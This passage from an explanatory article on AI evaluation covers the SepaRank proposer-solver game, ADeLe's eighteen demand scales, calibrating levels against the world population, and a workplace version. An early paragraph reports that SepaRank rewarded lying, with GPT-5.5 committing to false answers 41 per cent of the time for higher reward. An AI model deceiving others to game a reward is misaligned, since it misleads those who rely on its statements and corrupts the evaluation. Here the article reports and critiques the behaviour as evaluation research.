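GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 took the top two places in both versions, and GPT-4o mini came last. According to arxiviq, *Measuring intelligence beyond human* reports a correlation of 0.93 between the two rankings. SepaRank scores also correlated at 0.94 with the models' average on standard benchmarks. These results are encouraging but limited evidence, because the sample ranged from a small, old model to some much newer ones, and almost any reasonable test would put those in roughly the same order. SepaRank correlated at 0.95 with the general factor, but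 so did MMLU-Pro, an ordinary test of knowledge and reasoning.

The protocol also rewarded lying. In the program version, proposers committed to the program's true output 87 per cent of the time, but false commitments earned 2.4 times as much as true ones. GPT-5.5, the winner, committed to a false answer 41 per cent of the time, according to arxiviq. It sometimes reused the same kind of program with a true commitment in one round and a false one in another, which separated the solvers that relied on its commitments from those that didn't.

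Han and colleagues expected the game to draw on theory of mind, since a proposer has to anticipate what others will believe. A tester who wanted to know which model understands programs best would learn less from a game that rewards deception, though predicting a liar does take some skill. In the program version, the tester can easily fix this by running the program and scoring the solvers against its actual output, but no such check exists for open questions.

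Some questions separated the solvers by something other than ability. One asked whether "your player name" was among five listed names, so the literally correct answer depended on the solver. GPT-5.5 inferred that a proposer that asked such questions was answering for itself, and used this to predict the answer it had committed to. The models could also see earlier rounds and copy questions that had worked. Arxiviq reports that duplicates rose from 3 per cent of the ordinary-language questions in the first five rounds to 20 per cent in the last five, so later rounds added less new information than their number suggests.

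### What the rating leaves out

A SepaRank score combines two different skills, setting questions and answering them. Claude Opus 4.8 had the third-lowest loss as a solver in the program version but came fifth overall, because its questions were too easy. It had added helpful comments to 92 per cent of its programs. Someone choosing a model to check code would probably care about its rank as a solver and not its overall rank. Reporting a separate score for each skill would solve this problem.

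A SepaRank rating does not reveal what kinds of question a model is good at. If most of the models that propose questions write programs that depend on quirks of Python, the rating will mostly measure knowledge of Python. *Reevaluating open-ended evaluation of large language models* raises the same concern about Elo ratings, which chess and some AI leaderboards use to turn wins and losses into a single number. The paper examines whether a higher rating means progress across separate skills. It uses a simulation with independent skills, because real results don't reveal why a model improved. Researchers could look for kinds of ability in SepaRank by applying factor analysis to the solvers' answers, but the factors would depend on the 11 models and the questions they happened to ask.

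The rating is also only relative, like an IQ, and entering several versions of one model would change the panels that determine the other models' rewards. A proposer gains nothing by finding a weakness that all the solvers share. If they all give the same wrong answer with the same confidence, the variance is zero, and the proposer gets no more reward than for a question they all answer correctly.

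## ADeLe: rating tasks and models on eighteen scales

SepaRank depends on which models take part, but a tester can avoid this by rating the questions before any model answers them. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, which Lexin Zhou and colleagues published in *Nature* in April 2026, does this for 16,108 questions. Its method resembles the measurement layouts used in the Animal-AI arena, but a language model rates each question's demands, so a team can process thousands of existing questions. Zhou and colleagues call the collection ADeLe, short for annotated demand levels.

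### Fourteen abilities for people and machines

The scales grew out of a list of 14 abilities, meant to apply to both humans and machines, that Hernández-Orallo and the philosopher Karina Vold published in 2019. The abilities are memory, attention and search, planning, comprehension and expression, communication, quantitative and logical reasoning, conceptualisation and learning, modelling other minds, metacognition, emotion and self-control, navigation, vision, hearing, and sensorimotor interaction. Zhou and colleagues trace the list to hierarchies of human ability such as Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a book on animal cognition, and surveys of what AI researchers work on and test.

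In 2021 Songül Tolan and colleagues wrote a rubric for each ability and used it to judge whether tasks in workplaces and AI benchmarks required that ability. Each answer was yes or no, so adding two small numbers and solving an olympiad problem would both count as requiring quantitative reasoning. ADeLe replaces these answers with levels from 0 to 5+. It keeps the seven abilities that suit written questions, divides some of them, and adds scales for knowledge and for features that make a question harder without requiring more ability.

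| Group | Scales |
|---|---|
| Cognitive (11) | Attention and scanning; verbal comprehension; verbal expression; conceptualisation, learning and abstraction; identifying relevant information; critical thinking; knowing what one knows; modelling other minds; quantitative reasoning; logical reasoning; spatial and physical reasoning |
| Knowledge (5) | Natural sciences; social sciences and humanities; applied sciences; formal sciences; everyday knowledge |
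| Extraneous (2) | Atypicality; volume |

Volume covers questions that combine many easy steps. A model that gets each simple sum right 90 per cent of the time will get ten in a row right only 35 per cent of the time, although no single sum is harder. Atypicality is how unusual a question is, which matters because a model may reproduce the answer to a common one from its training data. A nineteenth measure, unguessability, runs from 0 to 100, and a good open-ended question scores 100.

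Zhou and colleagues treat two abilities as distinct if many tasks could conceivably require a lot of one and little of the other, even if the two usually go together in people or in models. Factor analysis can't use this criterion, because it finds only the differences that exist among the test-takers. Until 2024, for example, most language models didn't reason at length before answering, and reasoning scales may have barely distinguished them. A list of abilities based on those models might have left out reasoning just before it became important. But people have to decide which tasks are conceivable, and they may not think of abilities that only a machine has.

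### One scale, level by level

Each rubric describes its levels in ordinary language and gives three examples of each. These examples come from the rubric for conceptualisation, learning and abstraction:

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| 0 (none) | Recalling the name of Abraham Lincoln's father |
| 1 (very low) | Continuing the sequence a, c, e, g |
| 2 (low) | Inferring what a "brolly" is from a sentence in which Alice opens one as it starts to rain |
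| 3 (intermediate) | Finding good tactics in xiangqi (Chinese chess) by playing it, with experience only of ordinary chess |
| 4 (high) | Learning Go after chess and xiangqi, and seeing that one group of stones can serve several purposes at once |
| 5+ (very high) | Studying the blueprints of synthesisers, amplifiers and effect pedals, then designing a new electronic instrument |

The C-test also contains letter sequences, but it rates them by calculating the shortest and fastest program that prints them. A rubric is much less precise, but it also works for a legal question or a poem, for which nobody could do that calculation.

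The examples also show that a demand can depend on what the test-taker already knows. Someone who has never seen the word "brolly" has to infer its meaning, while a British reader just remembers it, so for that reader the question is level 0 on this scale. A language model's training text almost certainly included the word too, and probably a good deal about xiangqi. The rubric seems to be written for a person with particular gaps in their knowledge. The atypicality scale partly addresses this, but it rates how familiar the whole question is likely to be, not which parts of it a given model has learned.

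### GPT-4o as the rater

To build the collection, Zhou and colleagues took 63 tasks from 20 benchmarks, most of which AI researchers had presented at conferences in 2024. They started with 21,996 items and removed those that GPT-4o flagged as ambiguous, subjective or likely to have a wrong answer key. Later they also removed those on which two AI graders didn't clearly agree on whether GPT-4o had answered correctly. GPT-4o then rated the remaining 16,108 items on all 18 scales, making 289,944 ratings.

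Five of the researchers checked a sample of 50 items per scale, with three of them rating each item. When their ratings differed by two levels or more, they met to discuss the item and agree on a level. To measure agreement they used

r_WG = 1 − (variance of the ratings) / (variance expected from random ratings)

where 1 is perfect agreement and researchers usually consider anything above 0.7 good. Before the meeting, the humans' agreement with one another averaged 0.83 across the scales. GPT-4o's agreement with the human consensus averaged 0.86 and ranged from 0.75 to 0.94.

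These figures are respectable but compatible with frequent small disagreements, because two raters who are exactly one level apart on a six-level scale score 0.83. Some disagreements were larger. The human consensus was that a multiple-choice question about the results of fertilisation required no knowledge of applied science, but GPT-4o rated it level 4.

GPT-4o was also one of the 15 models that took the test, so it might have rated questions as hard because it couldn't answer them. Zhou and colleagues found almost no relationship, on average, between its disagreements with the humans and its wrong answers. DeepSeek-V3, a model from a different company, agreed with the human consensus nearly as well, at 0.83, and its ratings predicted models' results about equally well. The ratings therefore probably reflect more than GPT-4o's own weaknesses.

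A harder problem is that the humans and the language model may both miss what makes a question difficult for a machine. None of the 18 scales covers spelling, for example, so a rater would probably score the missing-letter questions that GPT-4 failed as low on every scale, and the failures would look like random mistakes.

### What the benchmarks demand

Researchers can use the ratings to check whether a benchmark measures what its designers intended. Zhou and colleagues call a benchmark sensitive to an ability if its items have an average level of at least 2 on that scale and a standard deviation of at least 1, so that the items cover a range of levels. They call it specific if its average level is below 2 on every scale it isn't supposed to measure. None of the 20 benchmarks was both sensitive and specific.

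| Benchmark | What it is supposed to measure | Scales to which it is sensitive | GPT-4o's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Service Examination | Logical reasoning | Knowledge of applied and social sciences | 73.5% |
| MedCalcBench | Medical calculation | Attention and scanning | 88.0% |
| TimeQA | Reasoning about the order of events | Everyday knowledge | 89.0% |
| SAT | Critical thinking, problem-solving and analysis | Atypicality | 98.3% |
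| OmniMath | Olympiad mathematics | Logical reasoning, abstraction, attention, identifying relevant information | 34.4% |

In MedCalcBench, a model has to find a patient's details in a long description before it can calculate anything, so a low score might mean only that it overlooked a number. A hospital that wanted help with calculations could therefore reject a model that might have been suitable if given the numbers in a table.

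No benchmark passed, but this is less damning than it sounds because the test for specificity is very strict when scales overlap. Across the collection, there are two cases in which the abstraction scale correlates at more than 0.8 with another cognitive scale, for metacognition or reasoning. A designer who writes hard abstraction problems will therefore tend to raise the demands for metacognition or reasoning too, and the benchmark will fail. Zhou and colleagues point out that the correlations depend on which benchmarks they chose, and that most of the others are low or moderate. Designers could write purer items, but existing benchmarks contain few of them.

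### From answers to an ability

To estimate a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues select items on which no other demand is higher than the demand on that scale. An item at level 3 for natural sciences and level 4 for logic counts towards logic but not towards natural sciences. They calculate the model's success rate at each level from 1 to 5 and fit a logistic curve. The model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time.

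For Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, about 3,785 items qualify for the natural sciences scale. The model answers 62 per cent of them correctly, and its success curve crosses 50 per cent at level 4.3, which is its ability score. Of these items, 699 are at level 5. If the test contained 500 copies of each of those, they would make up about 99 per cent of it, and the model's average score would fall below 40 per cent. Its ability score would stay at 4.3, because its success rate at level 5 wouldn't change and extra copies don't give that level more weight when the curve is fitted.

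Changing the kind of item could still change the estimate. Suppose a model has an 80 per cent chance of knowing the chemistry in a level-4 question and an independent 80 per cent chance of managing level-4 logic. It will correctly answer 80 per cent of the questions that need only the chemistry, but 64 per cent of those that need both. Both kinds count towards its natural sciences ability, so a collection with more mixed questions will give it a lower score. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates depend on how the demands correlate within the collection.

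In practice they calculate the ability as the area under the curve, which prevents negative values. The area is almost the same as the halfway point for a model that answers nearly all the easy questions correctly, but the two can differ for weak models. If a curve with a slope of 1 starts at 50 per cent at level 0, its halfway point is 0 but the area under it is 0.69.

Comparing these profiles, Zhou and colleagues found that larger models mainly had more knowledge, while models that reason at length before answering did better at quantitative and logical reasoning, at identifying relevant information and, more surprisingly, at modelling other minds. Even a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters showed some of these gains. In the Llama and DeepSeek families, the largest model scored little higher than the second-largest on most scales.

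### Can a model reason?

The profiles also help explain why some papers report that language models can reason and others report that they can't. One of the smaller DeepSeek models had abilities of 4.5 for quantitative reasoning, 4.3 for logical reasoning and 4.2 for abstraction, and these were its results on four tests that researchers describe as tests of reasoning:

| Test | Accuracy | Main demands |
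|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic problems) | 90.5% | Typically 2 for quantitative reasoning, 1 for logic and 0 for abstraction |
| OlymMATH Easy | 61.8% | Mostly around 3 for reasoning, with some items at 4 |
| GPQA (advanced science questions) | 59.1% | Less reasoning than OlymMATH Easy, but much more scientific knowledge |
| OlymMATH Hard | 13.3% | Mostly 4 for reasoning, with a few items at 5 |

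The levels show that the same ability can produce both the first result and the last, even though the first alone might suggest that the model reasons well and the last alone that it doesn't. The levels also suggest that the model has trouble with GPQA partly because it lacks scientific knowledge.

But the abilities don't explain why the score falls as far as 13.3 per cent. On a question where just one demand is at level 4, a model with an ability of 4.2 or more should succeed over half the time. The model's much lower score on OlymMATH Hard presumably reflects several high demands in the same question, and the profile doesn't specify how to combine them.

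Zhou and colleagues apply the same approach to RIMO, a benchmark with one set of olympiad problems that require a numerical answer and another that require a proof. Models did worse on the proofs, which RIMO's creators attributed to weaker mathematical reasoning. The ratings suggest that the two sets demand similar levels of reasoning, but that the proofs require considerably more skill in expression and metacognition. These extra demands are a plausible alternative explanation for the lower scores, though testing it would require proofs that are hard to find but easy to write up.

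### Predicting success on unfamiliar questions

The strongest evidence for the ratings is that they help predict which questions a model will get right. For each of the 15 models, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest, a standard method that combines many decision trees, to predict success from a question's 19 ratings. They measured the predictions by AUROC, the chance that a question the model got right received a higher predicted chance of success than one it got wrong. Guessing and predicting the model's average accuracy for every question both give 0.5.

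Predictions based on the ratings had an average AUROC of 0.84 on new items from familiar tasks. A Llama model trained on the full text of the questions did about as well. On entirely new tasks, the ratings scored 0.81, the Llama model 0.79 and a simpler method based on word meanings 0.74. On new benchmarks, the ratings scored 0.75, and the other two methods fell much further. The ratings also gave more accurate probabilities, which on familiar tasks were off by about 1 percentage point on average, compared with 3 or 4 for the other methods.

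The predictor that uses ratings also takes far less computation to train once the ratings exist. It took about four seconds per model on a laptop processor, while the Llama predictor took around 300 hours on a graphics processor.

It is less clear that good prediction requires 18 separate scales. In additional experiments, Zhou and colleagues gave the random forest less information:

| Information about each question | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
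|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 scales and unguessability | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| The six most useful ratings | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Only atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| One rating of overall difficulty from 1 to 5 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

For the last row, the team asked GPT-4o to rate the difficulty of each question. On new benchmarks, that one rating improved on guessing by about four-fifths as much as all 19 ratings together. Six ratings did almost as well as the full set. Zhou and colleagues reply that the most useful scales vary between families of models. Logical reasoning, for example, ranked second in importance for the Llama models but wasn't in the top ten for DeepSeek's. This is a good reason to keep the full list, although it doesn't show that every scale corresponds to a separate ability.

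The predictions in this table also don't use the ability profiles. Each random forest learns directly from one model's past successes and failures. To test whether abilities predict success, the team tried a formula that compares each ability a with the corresponding demand d:

S = ( average of σ(a − d)^r )^(1/r)

where σ is the same S-shaped function as in the measurement layouts, and the average also includes the chance of guessing the answer. When r is 1 this is an ordinary average, and as r approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, which gives more influence to the weakest match. The best setting, with r at 0.25, gave an AUROC of 0.76, only a little better than the 0.73 from a single rating of difficulty.

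In an example from the 2025 preprint, a model has four abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The preprint predicts failure because the second ability is far too low, but the formula gives the model about an even chance. Ignoring guessing, the four values of σ(a − d) are 0.73, 0.12, 0.95 and 0.88, and their geometric mean is 0.52. If the task needs all four abilities, multiplying the values would make more sense, and gives 7 per cent. Measurement layouts specify in advance whether one ability can make up for another, while this formula treats every question the same way.

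### Levels and shares of humanity

A model's ADeLe ability doesn't depend on how other models perform. Removing every other model would leave Llama's score at 4.3, but could completely change the factors that Burnell and colleagues found. However, the ADeLe levels are supposed to depend on how many people would succeed at a task.

Zhou and colleagues began with the knowledge scales, whose five levels roughly correspond to primary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate education. They estimated from education statistics that about one person in 10^(l−1) could answer a typical question at level l, and applied this rule of thumb to all the scales. By this rule, one person in ten succeeds at level 2 and one in ten thousand at level 5.

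Defining levels by the share of people who can answer a question correctly is meant to make different scales comparable. Without a common reference, a level-4 question in logic and a level-4 question in chemistry would have only the number in common. The share of people can serve as that reference even for abilities that have no natural unit.

The paper also formally defines an item's level as the highest l for which at least 95 per cent of random groups of 10^l people would include someone who answers it correctly. The definition must mean the lowest l, because a larger group is always more likely to include a solver. With that correction, between about 3 people in 10,000 and 3 in 1,000 should be able to answer a level-4 question, which fits the rule of thumb.

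Some of the examples clearly don't fit this scale. The paper suggests that a well-known false-belief test could be at level 4 for modelling other minds, which would mean that only one person in a thousand can pass it. In this test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the subject has to predict where Sally will look. Most five-year-olds can do this. GPT-4o and the human raters also both gave level 5 to a multiple-choice question about a celebrity who is deciding whether to deny some gossip. The question has four options, so guessing gives the right answer about a quarter of the time.

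These errors matter little when comparing two models on one scale, as long as the ratings put the questions in roughly the right order, but they matter much more when comparing one model's abilities across scales. If raters give high levels too readily to questions about modelling other minds, a model's 5 on that scale may be less impressive than its 4 in chemistry.

Zhou and colleagues also describe the scales as ratio scales, like length, so that level 6 is twice as demanding as level 3. They suggest that doubling the level should halve the log-odds of success, meaning the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If the log-odds were 2 at level 2, they would be 1 at level 4 and 0.5 at level 8, giving success rates of 88, 73 and 62 per cent. Halving would never bring the log-odds to zero, where the success rate is 50 per cent, so the model would have no ability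 score. The logistic curves in the study do fall below 50 per cent, so they can't follow this rule. The levels are safer to use for ordering questions than for saying that one is twice as demanding as another.

### Calibrating the scales on the world population

In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero and colleagues (2026) try to replace the rule of thumb with data. They keep the ADeLe rubrics and use the formula

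L = −log_B(p)

where p is the share of the world's population that would answer an item correctly and B is a base that they estimate separately for each scale. If B is 10, an item that one person in a thousand can answer is at level 3, one level lower than under the rule of thumb.

The choice of the base B greatly affects what the levels mean. If one person in 16 could solve the questions that raters put at level 4, B would be 2, and one person in 32 could solve questions at level 5. If B were 10, one person in 100,000 could solve questions at level 5.

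Nobody has given these tests to a representative sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues started with published results from international school tests (PISA and TIMSS), an open collection of reasoning tests, a large British health study and a set of questions designed to test the reliability of language models. They then asked a language model to estimate how the rest of the world would do. They gave it the question, the correct answer, a description of the people who took the test and their success rate. They also told it to allow for differences in age, schooling, health and language, and for how much people forget after leaving school.

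The researchers checked the method by giving the language model results from part of a sample and comparing its estimates with the results of the whole sample. The best prompts produced low errors and mostly kept the questions in the right order. The calibrated scales suggest that current AI systems rank higher relative to humans in knowledge than in other abilities.

The check is useful but can't confirm the estimates for the whole world. It is much easier to use one group of pupils' results on a school test to predict the results of all the pupils who took it than to predict how a 70-year-old farmer who never went to school would do. A language model's training data includes far more text by and about some populations than others, so its errors may be largest for the people the original samples left out.

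The highest levels are especially hard to check. If one person in 10,000 can answer a question, a study of 10,000 people will include one such person on average, and may easily include none. Tests for schoolchildren probably contain very few questions that hard, so the top of the scale depends on extrapolating from much easier ones.

Romero and colleagues compare their approach to James Watt's use of horsepower, which let people compare the power of a mill with that of a light bulb. This is a fair defence of using a familiar reference. But engineers can measure engines stronger than any horse, while this formula needs at least one person who can answer the question. With a base of 10 and about 8 billion people, the scale therefore ends just below level 10.

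### A version for the workplace

*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, from August 2026, adapts ADeLe's method for employers. Prunty and colleagues choose their own 18 abilities and write new rubrics for them. The abilities fall into four groups: memory, executive control, understanding of objects and space, and social and communicative abilities. Some of these, such as memory, are missing from ADeLe. The levels are again based on the share of people who could meet a demand, but Prunty and colleagues describe this as an intuitive guide. Most adults could meet a level 1 demand, while only a small minority could meet a level 5 demand.

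Rating every task in a job with these rubrics would take far too long, so the team asked 410 employees in six occupational fields how important each ability was to their work. The answers were fairly similar across kinds of work. Results for the six AI systems in the study also varied less between model families than between abilities, so an employer may learn more from knowing which abilities a task requires than from comparing model families.

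However, the employees' answers measure how important each ability is to a job, not how much of it the job demands. Prunty and colleagues explain the value of ability profiles with a high jumper who can clear two metres and will therefore fail at three. That prediction requires knowing the height of the bar. Suppose a system scores 4 for reasoning and 2 for memory, and employees give these weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The weighted average is 3.5 whether the job requires remembering one name or a thousand. The team therefore recommends using the scores to choose which tasks to try first, and says that employers still need to run a pilot.

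The study also defends using a language model as rater, on the grounds that the model only applies rubrics that human experts wrote, which is a different task from answering the questions. This argument is reasonable for questions that human experts can rate themselves, but it will become less convincing as the questions get harder, because fewer people will be able to check the ratings. Some of ADeLe's human raters already found the hardest items beyond their expertise.

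### Where the scales run out

The highest level, 5+, covers everything from a very hard exam question to a problem that nobody has solved. Zhou and colleagues had few good items at that level, and the best models they tested still had success rates well above zero on them, so any ability score above 5 is an extrapolation. The strongest model, OpenAI's o1 from December 2024, answered 84 per cent of all the items correctly.

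To extrapolate, the team assumes that every model fails at level 20, and gives this assumed point as much weight as all the real data combined. For a model that fails some of the real questions, the data still largely determine where the curve falls. But if a model answered everything correctly up to level 5, a curve that falls steeply at level 7 would fit its results about as well as one that falls steeply at level 15. The leading models of late 2026 are much stronger than o1, so measuring them would require harder questions and new levels. Zhou and colleagues intend to add both without changing the existing levels, which would keep old and new models on the same scales.

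The scales also cover only abilities that can be tested through questions and answers in written English. Spatial reasoning, for example, means reasoning about a description of a space, so a high score doesn't show that a system could find its way around a room. The method could include images or robots if somebody wrote suitable rubrics. Including an ability that people can't recognise would be harder, because every scale must be understandable to humans.

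Even with suitable rubrics, few living things could take a test this long. At one question a minute, a person would need about 268 hours to answer all 16,108 items. A shorter version with 6,179 items gives similar profiles for language models, but would still take a person more than 100 hours. Prunty and colleagues suggest giving people small selections of the rated items, as in an ordinary psychological test. This would place people and language models on the same scales, though people's scores would be less precise. A crow would need a new set of tasks, and someone would have to decide what level each task should be given on the scales.
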